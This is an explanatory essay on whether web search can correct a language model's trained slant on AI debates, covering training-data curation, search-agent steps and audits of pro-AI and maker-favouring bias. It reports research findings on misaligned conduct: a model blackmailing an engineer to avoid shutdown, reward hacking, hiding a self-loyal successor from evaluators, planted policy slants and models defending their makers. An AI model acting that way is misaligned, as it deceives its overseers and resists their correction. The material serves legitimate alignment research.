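# Can web search correct a language model's trained slant on AI topics?

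## How a trained slant arises and how an assistant searches the web

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. What a model can write from memory depends on its training text, and its developer chooses which documents to include and how often each one appears. Many assistants can now also search the web before they answer. These search-augmented assistants open pages and cite them, so the model can read text that was missing from its training.

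Disputes about AI are an awkward case because some of the companies that train the models are also parties to them. If the training data included very few warnings of catastrophe or arguments for regulation, for example, a web search might supply them. Whether it can depends on what the model failed to learn and on who makes the choices during the search.

### From web pages to a finished model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Most companies keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a whole family of models with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The developers filtered out spam, repetition and non-English text, which cut the raw web pool by 84.6 percent to 38.7 billion documents, and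 then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. Small classifier programs sorted these into 24 topics, including "Politics", and divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality. The developers could then raise or lower the share of training data that came from each of the 480 resulting bins.

Sorting documents by quality and adjusting how much of each topic to use both favor some kinds of text over others. A document's quality score rises when it resembles the good examples, which here included simplified explanations and chatbot conversations. A legal brief or a manifesto may well score worse than a friendly explainer, whatever its merits. Ettinger and colleagues chose the topic mix by training many tiny models on different mixes and calculating which would do best on a set of test tasks. The chosen mix gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than the web does. Nobody was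 trying to tilt the model's opinions, but the tasks tested mathematics, coding and question answering, so the scores would not show whether a political argument had been lost from the training data.

Two tools can reduce a view's presence much more directly. One is filtering, which removes documents on a chosen subject from the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project that filtered training text as a safeguard for openly released models, used a blocklist to flag suspect documents. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in a shorter, later stage. The milder version added a classifier in the later stage to check the flagged documents, and the share removed there fell to 4.96 percent. The classifier had therefore classified close to half of the documents flagged in that stage as harmless.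 A blocklist for "AI takeover" would have the same problem, because it would flag warnings about a takeover but also an economist's rebuttal of them and a news report on a parliamentary debate about the subject.

Upsampling means adding or repeating documents of a chosen kind so that they make up more of the training text. Ettinger and colleagues give an example that removes the worst 40 percent of a topic's documents and includes the best 5 percent seven times.

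Filtering out some documents and repeating others can produce the same proportions but harm a model in different ways. In an invented example, a collection holds 1,000 documents on AI policy, of which 200 warn of catastrophe, 400 are optimistic and 400 are neither. A developer who filters out 150 of the warnings leaves 50 in 850, or 5.9 percent. A developer who keeps every warning and makes each optimistic document appear seven times ends up with 200 in 3,400, which is also 5.9 percent. But the second model can still learn from all the warnings, including their names, dates and reasoning. Two models could therefore lean the same way in conversation but differ a good deal in what they know. Researchers have also deliberately changed how training text portrays AI to see how this affects the model.

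After pretraining, a model goes through post-training, which uses example conversations and ratings to teach it how to behave as an assistant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining, 150 billion in the stages between, and 45 billion in post-training, which is less than one percent of the total. Yet post-training teaches the model's manner, including whether it offers an opinion, whether it lists several sides, and how long its answers are. Raters who prefer short and reassuring answers could lead the model to stop expressing a view that had survived pretraining.

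All this may produce a slant, meaning a steady tendency to give some views on a contested question more room, credit or favourable wording than others. A single lopsided answer does not establish a slant, because it can occur by chance. A slant is also not necessarily bad. For example, few people would want to fix a model's tendency to give astrology little room. A model's prior is narrower than its slant. It is what the model would answer or favour on a given question before reading any retrieved text, and it can be tested by asking the question with search switched off.

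### What a model loses when a view is thinned out

Suppose a model's training data rarely included the view that governments should restrict the training of more powerful models. The model might lack facts, such as who proposed a restriction, when, and in which bill. It might lack the arguments, so that it can report that some people want a restriction but can't explain why. Or it might be able to give both the facts and the arguments, but not treat the view as important enough to mention. An examiner could draw the view out of that last model with one pointed question, but an ordinary user who asked a general question would never see it.

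Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the text the model reads before it answers. It looks well suited to supplying the missing facts, because a fact often fits in one sentence, which the model only has to find and repeat in its answer. Tools for this already exist because every model needs them for events after its training ended.

Arguments are harder to pick up from a news report. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* summarises an essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. In that summary, the essay argues roughly that people can lose control of even a system designed to follow human instructions if its abilities pass the point where they understand its decisions. It concludes that society should limit how far such systems exceed people and require safeguards before each threshold. A news report has space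 for this outline but not for the objections, the replies, or the reasons to think understanding would fail. A model that absorbed the surrounding debate in training could fill in the rest. Without that background, it may repeat the conclusion as a bare assertion, so the view appears in its answer but looks weak.

The model's sense that a view matters is a less straightforward case, because it comes into play before any page is retrieved. It affects whether the model searches, what it searches for and which results it opens. But search results can also be evidence that a view matters, as when a neutral search returns five reports of people demanding limits. Retrieval could fail completely here or work rather well, and we cannot tell which from the mechanism alone.

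### One question, followed through a search

Consider a user who types: "Should governments limit the training of more powerful AI?" *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) gives a compact description of what a search-augmented assistant does next. At each step $t$ the model has a history

$$H_t = q \oplus (a_0, d_0) \oplus \cdots \oplus (a_{t-1}, d_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the user's question, each $a$ is something the model did, each $d$ is what came back from the search engine, and the sign $\oplus$ joins one piece to the end of another. The model then picks its next action, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t)$. If the action is a search, the engine returns its top-ranked documents $d_t$, and the history grows to $H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (a_t, d_t)$, the old history with the new pair added at the end. If the action is an answer, the process stops. The symbol $\theta$ stands for everything the model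 learned in training, and it sits behind every single action. Outside text enters only through the $d$ terms.

The model normally decides whether to search. OpenAI tells developers that the model can choose to search or not depending on the prompt, and Google describes Gemini as judging whether a search "can improve the answer". According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for things that are current or changing and answers directly from "stable knowledge" such as established facts. The sample question falls between the two. A model could answer it as a timeless question of political philosophy, but there is also a steady flow of relevant news. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for the US government to be given the power to halt AI development temporarily, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports.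 If training has led a model to treat the question as settled, it has less reason to search for such news.

People can override the model's decision about whether to search. A ChatGPT user can select Search by hand, and a company that builds on Claude can write instructions that make it search more or less readily. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls such standing guidance "harness instructions" and treats it as an influence separate from the model's own decision.

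*Writing the queries.* The model also chooses the search terms. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the assistant typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, reads the first results, and may then send more specific queries. If the user has turned on memory, the queries can also include saved facts about that user. For the sample question, a model might type "government limits on AI training arguments", "AI regulation cost to innovation", or "AI training pause proposal catastrophic risk". All three are reasonable, but they target different parts of the web. Microsoft offers a simpler mode that sends the user's own words to the search tool and uses the top-ranked sources, without multi-step planning, so the model has no influence on the query.

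The search engine then ranks pages by relevance and returns a short list, and the model cannot read a page that the engine leaves out. OpenAI says only that its ranking uses multiple factors meant to find relevant, reliable information. Developers can narrow the field beforehand with lists of allowed or blocked sites. In the autumn of 2026, a neutral query could plausibly bring up *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026), a survey of the arguments for The Straits Times. It could equally bring up Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*, which includes President Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge, or TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, which covers experts who doubt a slowdown and China's description of the idea as a "Cold War tactic". None of these is a fringe page, but a model that read only one would get a different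 picture of the debate depending on which one it read.

*Choosing what to read.* The model then decides which results to read. OpenAI's tool has separate actions for running a search, opening a page and finding a phrase within it, so a result can appear in the list and go unread. Anthropic's basic tool loads every result into the context, which is all the text the model can see while it writes. In newer versions, Claude can write a small program that first filters the results and keeps only what Claude judges relevant, so its training influences which evidence reaches the context.

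The model weighs the pages against its prior without the search engine. Amani and colleagues describe the last stage of a search as combining several sources, which may contradict each other, with the model's existing knowledge. Suppose the model's prior is that only a few activists want limits on training, and the results show the heads of two leading AI companies asking for them. The model could revise its prior. It could also keep it and present the news as a publicity move, or mention the news only in a clause beginning "some argue".

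When the model summarises its sources, it decides what to keep, in what order and in whose words. Small errors at this step can misstate a source's position. For example, Amodei urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors, according to The Business Times. Anthropic separately set itself an experimental waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, Business Standard reports. A summary that merges these two positions, or shortens both to "Anthropic wants a ban", includes the view but misstates it.

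The model attaches citations by linking parts of its text to pages, and the provider's software sets the format. Google's version marks the start and end of the text that each address supports. Anthropic's includes up to 150 characters of the cited page, which is enough for a date or a name but hardly enough for an argument. OpenAI notes that the model often consults more pages than it cites, and warns that citations can be incomplete or incorrect. A reader who checks the links therefore sees only part of what the model read, and a view absent from the citations may still have appeared in the results.

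### When a view counts as restored

Researchers who study how models handle disagreement use the term Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of positions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as bringing several defensible perspectives into the open and not compressing them into one canonical reply. To measure it one needs a list. Write $\mathcal{O}_H$ for a reference set of viewpoints that people support and $\mathcal{O}_M$ for the viewpoints in the model's answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) then defines

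$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_M|}.$$

Validity is needed because an answer could otherwise score full coverage by listing every imaginable position, including ones that nobody holds. From here on, viewpoint coverage means the share of a fixed list of positions on a question that an answer states accurately. This is slightly stricter than the first formula, since an inaccurate statement such as "Anthropic wants a ban" gets no credit.

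For the sample question, a list might contain these six positions:

- Governments should be able to halt development temporarily (Amodei).
- Limits should apply to how far AI exceeds people (Altman and Brockman).
- Tighter rules would help China (Trump).
- Fears of extinction distract from nearer threats, a possibility that Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) put to its experts.
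- It is difficult to regulate something that nobody fully understands without also limiting its benefits, an argument of some technology leaders in KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*.
- The public should have a say in the rules, and not only companies with conflicts of interest, as the communication scholar Isabelle Freiling told KSL.

An answer that states three of these positions correctly and invents two others has a coverage of 3/6 and a validity of 3/5. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and what happened when the judges disagreed. Someone else compiling the list might split the China argument in two, or drop the sixth position because it concerns procedure.

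Coverage also doesn't measure how much of the answer discusses each view. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which deals with medical decisions, uses two scores for this reason. The first is 1 if the answer discusses a consideration and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the proportion of sentences that discuss it. If one sentence in ten discusses Amodei's proposal, the first score is 1 and the second is 0.1. An answer can therefore cover every view and still have a marked slant.

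The standard here is that a view with serious support should be visible to an ordinary reader of the answer, in a form its supporters would recognise. Requiring equal space for every view would be a mistake, because positions differ in how much evidence and how many informed people support them, and equal space would hide that. The requirement would also be easy to game, since anyone could triple a view's space by splitting it into three.

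Restoration occurs when search brings back a view that a model omits or underrates when it answers from memory. Testing for it requires comparing two answers to the same question, one with search and one without, position by position. Comparing only the number of positions covered can mislead. Suppose the answer from memory states the China argument, the worry about nearer threats and the difficulty of regulating. With search, the model keeps the first two, drops the third and adds Amodei's proposal. Coverage is 3/6 both times, even though search has restored one view and removed another.

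## What slant on AI topics has been measured

Web search can correct a model's slant only if the model neglects some views about AI. Researchers have measured several slants on AI topics, but most of their tests concern how a model behaves, which careers it recommends or how it discusses its own maker. There is much less evidence on how models describe the debate over AI risk and regulation.

### Changing how training text portrays AI

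Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four language models whose training text differed only in its material about AI. They suspected that training a model on many accounts of AI systems turning on people makes it more likely to act that way. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The researchers trained each one on about 500 billion tokens of general web text, then about 50 billion tokens of a higher-quality mix.

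Tice and colleagues trained four models. They trained the first on all the web text. For the second, they removed documents flagged by a blocklist, which caught general discussion of AI as well as hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the later mix, and they replaced the flagged documents with repeats of the remaining ones. They trained the other two models on all the web text plus synthetic documents written by other language models, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens. In one set of synthetic documents, AI characters took misaligned actions, which go against the wishes of the people they work for, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. In the other set, the characters behaved well, often after considering a misaligned action and deciding against it.

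The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model must design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 article-based questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The 1,503 textbook-based questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spread beyond the situations the documents covered.

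| Training text | Misaligned choices, article-based questions | Misaligned choices, textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Negative portrayals added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive portrayals added | 9% | 6% |

The positive portrayals did more than teach the model the answers to particular questions, since the textbook figure fell almost as far as the figure for the rehearsed questions. The negative portrayals had a small effect on the rehearsed questions and none on the others.

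All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on positive portrayals still benefited from them afterwards. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of article-based questions, against 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on negative portrayals no longer showed their effect and chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

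Adding positive documents only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training gave a final rate of 15.2 percent, close to the 13.2 percent from adding them throughout. A developer could therefore change how an existing model behaves without repeating its pretraining.

These results come from small models, with one training run each, and from questions that allow only two answers. More fundamentally, Tice and colleagues measured which action a model picks when it plays an AI assistant in a scenario, and did not ask it what people think about AI. The results therefore don't show whether a model describes the debate about AI fairly. A model could pick the aligned action every time and still give a full and fair account of why some researchers want to stop building such systems, or do badly on the scenarios and describe the debate very optimistically.

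Upsampling also did not remove any views from the text. A warning that made up 1 percent of the text before Tice and colleagues added their documents would still make up about 0.99 percent afterward. A model trained on five billion tokens about well-behaved AI systems might describe the dangers as smaller, but that would be a change in emphasis, and the study did not measure it.

The filtered model is more likely to have lost views, because its blocklist removed most discussion of AI, whether hopeful or fearful. It scored almost the same as the unfiltered model on general tests (averaging 0.48 against 0.49), but those tests, like the ones behind Olmo 3's topic mix, don't measure whether the model can still explain the case for a licensing law. It is a separate question whether the model could make good use of that case if it first encountered it in a search result. Tice and colleagues released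 the models, so other researchers can test them on the AI debate with search on and off.

The results also give a company that only wants a better-behaved model little reason to delete critics' warnings about AI. Filtering out over 9 percent of the text lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article-based questions, while adding about 1 percent lowered them by 36 points. Tice and colleagues do see a use for filtering in some cases, such as detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which might help the model work out when someone is watching. They also suggest that developers could put existing discussion of misalignment into a new context, which might keep a warning in the training text but change how it comes across.

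### What developers say they have done

Anthropic has been unusually open about changing how AI appears in Claude's training text. Its researchers had found that models from many companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training had not prepared Claude for such situations, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. They think this most likely came from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that the model was continuing a familiar story.

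As a remedy, Anthropic's researchers generated 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Training on these stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, although they were not about blackmail. A larger set, which combined documents about the constitution with positive fiction, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, according to the general-reader version of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

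Olmo 3 was pretrained on more than 400,000 times as much text as these 14 million tokens of stories. In its experiments, Anthropic added the stories after pretraining, so they did not displace any of the original text.

The company was blunter in public, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2026). Futurism's *Blame Game* sceptically described this as shifting responsibility for Claude's behaviour onto humanity at large, journalists included. The criticism has some force, since a company chooses its training data and is responsible for the finished model's behaviour. But it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, and the experiments by Tice and colleagues are consistent with it.

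Nonfiction probably has this effect too. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to "reward hack" (get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) but didn't demonstrate it. Afterwards, the models reward hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. If commentary can change behaviour, a developer has a motive to care about news reports and safety research as well as fiction about dangerous AI. Efforts to make a model behave better could then start to affect what it knows about the AI debate.

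There is no public evidence that a deployed assistant has lost views on AI because its developer curated the training text. Anthropic's posts describe adding portrayals, and the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* was a research model that no assistant runs on. Most training recipes are private, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, but claims that a particular assistant has had its AI critics "filtered out" are speculation for now.

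A model can be deliberately trained to have a slant on AI policy. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports tests of a detection method on AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours that researchers practise detecting. One of these models expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. The method produced a related but broader description, that the model advocates rapid deployment of very capable AI and dismisses precautionary safety review. An auditor who relied on that description would know that the model's output on AI policy was slanted, but might miss that the planted behaviour concerned particular laws.

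### Slants in the answers of existing models

The closest thing to an audit of the debate itself is a study of catastrophic risk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The models had no web access and no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question), so their answers are a fair measure of their priors. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median was 5 percent, their mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

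On this question, the models do not seem to downplay the danger. Their typical answer is twice the researchers' median, although it is below the researchers' mean. The models' estimates are also much closer together than the researchers'. A group of ten researchers might include one who thinks the risk is negligible and another who thinks it is more likely than not. Kauk also found that the spread among models shrank, from a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points for those released before March 5, 2026 to 3.4 for later ones. The more expensive models gave higher estimates.

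The models also mostly gave the same reason. When offered four possible causes, they selected loss of control over AI in 88 percent of answers and competitive pressure in 10 percent. They almost never selected organisational failures or malicious use, such as by terrorists.

The format explains part of this agreement. Kauk asked for one number and one cause, so a model had little room to report that experts disagree, as it might well have in an ordinary conversation. About 18 percent of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, which suggests some models were repeating published estimates. Kauk does not settle whether the agreement comes from training data or post-training.

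A slant in favour of AI is much clearer when the subject is money. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, first tested 17 models with 100 requests for advice on investments, fields of study, careers and start-up ideas. Each request asked for five ranked suggestions without mentioning AI. Proprietary models, which only their owners can run, included AI in 88 percent of the lists, at an average rank of 1.22 when it appeared. Openly released models included it in 75 percent, at an average rank of 1.79.

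Such advice may be perfectly good, and there is no correct answer to compare it with. Trabelsi and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions asked for the "top" or "best" options right now, a wording that other research has found to bring up AI more often. They therefore also asked for salaries, where official records provide an answer. For each job they calculated

$$\text{SPB} = \frac{\hat{Y} - Y}{Y} \times 100,$$

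where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's estimate, $Y$ is the real salary, and SPB stands for signed percent bias. They then compared jobs with and without AI in the title that matched in occupation, place, industry and hours. Suppose, for example, that a model overestimates an AI job by 12 percent and its matched counterpart by 2 percent. The slant towards AI is then 10 percentage points, however well AI jobs really pay. The actual average for proprietary models was 10.29 points, and for openly released models it was 4.24.

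In a third test, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the internal representation of "Artificial Intelligence" in 12 of the openly released models with the representations of phrases such as "The leading academic discipline". AI was closer to these phrases than any of 13 other fields was. It was also the closest to "The most disappointing academic discipline" and similar phrases, so the result is better read as a sign of AI's prominence in the models than of a slant in its favor. A later version of the paper drops this test.

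That version uses 11 newer models and a more convincing experiment on salaries. Changing only a job's title to one connected with AI raised the models' salary estimates by 10.17 percent. The researchers put the excess over the real difference in pay at 7.32 percent, which implies that the AI titles pay a little under 3 percent more. The same models also overestimated the number of students completing AI degree programmes by 28 percent relative to neighbouring computing programmes. All 11 models leaned the same way, but their results are not independent because they learned from much of the same text.

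These findings don't show how the models would describe a proposed limit on AI training. A model can overestimate AI salaries and still report the arguments for regulation accurately. Together with Kauk's results, the findings suggest that the models have no single slant on AI across everything they write.

Two further audits tested whether models favour the companies that made them. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI models for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning and other uses, then compared the rankings with the ranked models' scores on performance tests. All three companies' models favoured their own maker. On average, they ranked its models 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, or about one place higher in every fifth list. OpenAI's models did this most. The effect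 is small, and test scores are an imperfect guide to which model is best.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest possible origins for their results, including enthusiastic public writing about AI, training models to present themselves as AI assistants, and raters' preference for ambitious answers. Neither they nor Dubash and Friedler attribute their results to deliberate curation.

The other audit comes closer to what happens after a search, because the researchers gave the models the documents. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 kinds of question. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. To separate loyalty from general good manners, Finke and Casper fitted the scores to

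$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_{c(i)}\,\chi(c(i),j) + \epsilon_{ijkt}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, and the next four terms account for how positive the model is in general, how mild the story is, how lenient the judge is and the type of question. The term $\chi$ is 1/2 when the story concerns the model's own company and −1/2 when it does not, so $\theta$ measures the extra favour a company receives from its own models. The last term is random error. On a scale where 1 would be total loyalty, $\theta$ was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. There was no clear effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

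In one exchange, Finke and Casper gave DeepSeek's model an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, called the claim unsubstantiated and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over copyrighted data. Each of these points is defensible, so only a comparison of many such answers across companies shows that the models treat their own makers more favorably.

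### What new documents can change

A slant can come from the make-up of the web, deliberate curation, post-training, or the instructions of whoever runs the assistant. Any of these could produce the same lopsided answer, but the chance of correcting it with search depends heavily on the source.

If the web contains more enthusiasm about AI than criticism of it, a model trained on a broad sample will pick up that balance without anyone intending it. Search helps if the web has changed since training, as it did when the heads of leading AI companies began asking for limits. It also helps where reliable figures exist, since salary statistics, for example, can replace the model's inflated guess. But search draws on the same web, so a user who asks for the most promising industries will probably get pages that recommend AI, and the model will then cite those pages in support of its existing slant.

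In principle, search has the best chance of correcting slant caused by deliberate filtering, because an essay removed from the training data can still be found online. The model must still look for it and make sense of it. With upsampling, there is no missing essay to find. If repeated portrayals of trustworthy AI have inclined a model to treat warnings as far-fetched, it may read every page that search returns the same way.

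Post-training shapes how a model answers, so it affects the answer whatever the model retrieves. Finke and Casper found that a slant can persist even when the relevant article is in the model's context, although they cannot say where that slant came from. They consider three possible explanations: a company trained it in intentionally, it arose by accident (for instance, from employees' writing in the training data), or the model developed the goal of protecting its maker on its own.

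In at least 23 answers in their transcripts, two Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested, specifically when the news was more recent than their training. One wrote that the user might be checking whether it would "credulously accept fabricated documents that cast Anthropic negatively". Caution about surprising documents is sensible because some are forged, but search is supposed to supply recent and surprising news, and a model that treats such news as suspect will not correct its prior. This suspicion can't be the main explanation for the loyalty effect, since adjusting for the models' training dates left the results almost unchanged.

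Operator instructions are the easiest cause of slant to change, but they can be the hardest to overcome with retrieved pages because they sit in the same context and can determine how the model uses those pages. Finke and Casper recount that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to the instructions for Grok, xAI's assistant, that targeted sources saying Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Under an instruction like that, finding more such sources does not help.

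Evidence from shopping suggests that instructions can also change what users do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational assistant. Without the participants' knowledge, a random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. Persuasion by the assistants nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, their quality cannot explain the difference. Policy questions differ from book purchases, though, and people may resist persuasion more on a subject they care about.

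An operator can also instruct an assistant to look for opposing views and report them fairly, without retraining it. Researchers can test for the effect of instructions more easily than for the other causes, by putting the same question to the model with and without them. Kauk's models had no such instructions, so their agreement on 10 percent must come from somewhere in their training.

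## Whether a model can use views it was not taught

Once a search has put a page arguing for limits on AI training into the model's context, the model only has to read it. Researchers can test this step separately by giving the model the right text directly.

### Reading about an unfamiliar subject

*Deep Ignorance*, which removed text about one scientific field from the pretraining data of several models, contains the most direct test. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn 1,000 abstracts of papers from that field into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. An expert would know each answer without help, while anyone else would find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract also in the context.

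*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered model did little better than guessing when it answered from memory, but when it was given text to consult, it scored only slightly below the model trained on unfiltered text. The developers suggest that the best answers may combine what a model learned in training with what it has just read, which would explain the remaining gap.

This is good news for restoration, but the test was easy. The developers compare it to retrieval that works perfectly, with no noisy, misleading or conflicting text. The models also had no post-training and could not follow instructions, so they could not have given a fair summary of a debate on request.

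The unfiltered model didn't know the field very well either. On a different four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing scores 25 percent, it scored 43.0 percent and the two main filtered models scored 34.0 and 35.4 percent, according to EleutherAI's model page, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. On a broad test of general knowledge, the same three models scored 44.9, 44.8 and 43.2 percent. Filtering had removed knowledge of one subject but barely affected the ability to read about it, and the open-book questions mostly tested that ability.

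A model trained without the debate about AI might be in a similar position. Tice and colleagues designed their data filter to keep basic knowledge of the technology, so their model should at least understand the words in an article about licensing AI developers.

Post-training can impair a model's ability to use the text it is given more than filtering its training data does. *Deep Ignorance* also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the open-book questions even though the answers were in the context. Circuit breaking is a far more drastic and deliberate step than the ordinary tuning of an assistant's tone. But the result means that a model may be unable to use a page in its context, and that the kind of training behind a gap in its knowledge matters more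 than the size of the gap.

### Facts, arguments and weight

In the open-book test, the abstract contained the right answer, so the model only had to find it. With an essay that argues for limits on AI training, the model must also fill in the background and decide how much space the argument deserves in its answer. It can't decide this from the essay alone, because a text that argues for a view doesn't usually contain a reliable account of how many informed people share it or how well it has stood up to criticism.

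Some pages report how opinion is spread. For example, a model that reads the survey of AI researchers that Kauk used for comparison can report the spread of their views as a fact. So retrieval could also help a model decide how much weight to give each view, if it brings back surveys and reviews of the debate as well as advocacy. The open-book test doesn't measure how well a model would use those surveys and reviews.

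*Deep Ignorance* notes that filtering training data worked well for removing scientific knowledge, while other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The paper speculates that filtering works better on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small number of documents, than on propensities, which are general tendencies in how a model behaves. A propensity doesn't depend on any particular fact, so removing a set of documents may not remove it.

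A slant on AI could be partly a gap in knowledge and partly a propensity. If a model doesn't know what a proposed law would do, one page can fill that gap. A habit of treating warnings as exaggerated looks more like a propensity, and no page can supply the opposite habit the way an abstract can supply an answer. The hypothesis hasn't been tested on opinions, but if it holds, search should restore the content of missing views more reliably than it changes how much weight the model gives them.

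### When one page contradicts the model

In the cases so far, the model had no firm answer of its own. A knowledge conflict arises when retrieved text contradicts the model's prior, or when retrieved texts contradict each other. Two sets of experiments from 2023 and 2024 measured what models of that time did in each case. They used factual questions, whose answers can be checked.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models over 1,200 questions about drug dosages, sports records, recent news, dates, names and places. They asked each question first without help and then with a passage that contained an answer. They also made altered copies of each passage, multiplying numbers by factors of 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with variants that ranged from plausible to comical.

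One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams from memory, but the correct answer was 30. It changed its answer to 30 when the passage gave that dose, and to 45 when the passage was altered to give 45. It kept its answer of 20 when the altered passage gave 3, 12 or 300.

When the passage was right and the models' own answer was wrong, they gave the passage's answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, kept their own 4 to 7 percent of the time, and otherwise gave a third answer. News questions showed the largest gain, since most of the news was too recent for the models to know. GPT-4o answered 8.8 percent of those questions correctly from memory and 97.1 percent with the correct passage.

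The models also adopted false claims. When GPT-4o was right and the passage was wrong, it switched to the wrong answer 61 percent of the time. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, did so 31 percent of the time. A high rate of adoption therefore isn't enough to show good judgement. Some of the same readiness that lets a model take up a neglected view would also let it replace an accurate view with a misleading one.

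Confidence made a difference. For the three models that revealed the probabilities behind their words, Wu and colleagues took the probability that the model had given its own answer from memory, $p$, and fitted a straight line to how often it adopted the passage's answer:

$$P(\text{adopts the passage}) \approx a - b\,p.$$

The slope $b$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.45, depending on the subject and the model. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.3 on one question and 0.9 on another, it is less likely to accept a contradicting passage on the second question, by 6 percentage points at the shallowest slope and 27 at the steepest. Confidence mattered more for subjects such as dates and less for subjects such as news.

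This is roughly how a reader should behave, needing more persuasion on matters they know well. But a model's confidence comes from its training text. If a developer has repeated one side of a debate many times in that text, the repetition may make the model confident regardless of the evidence.

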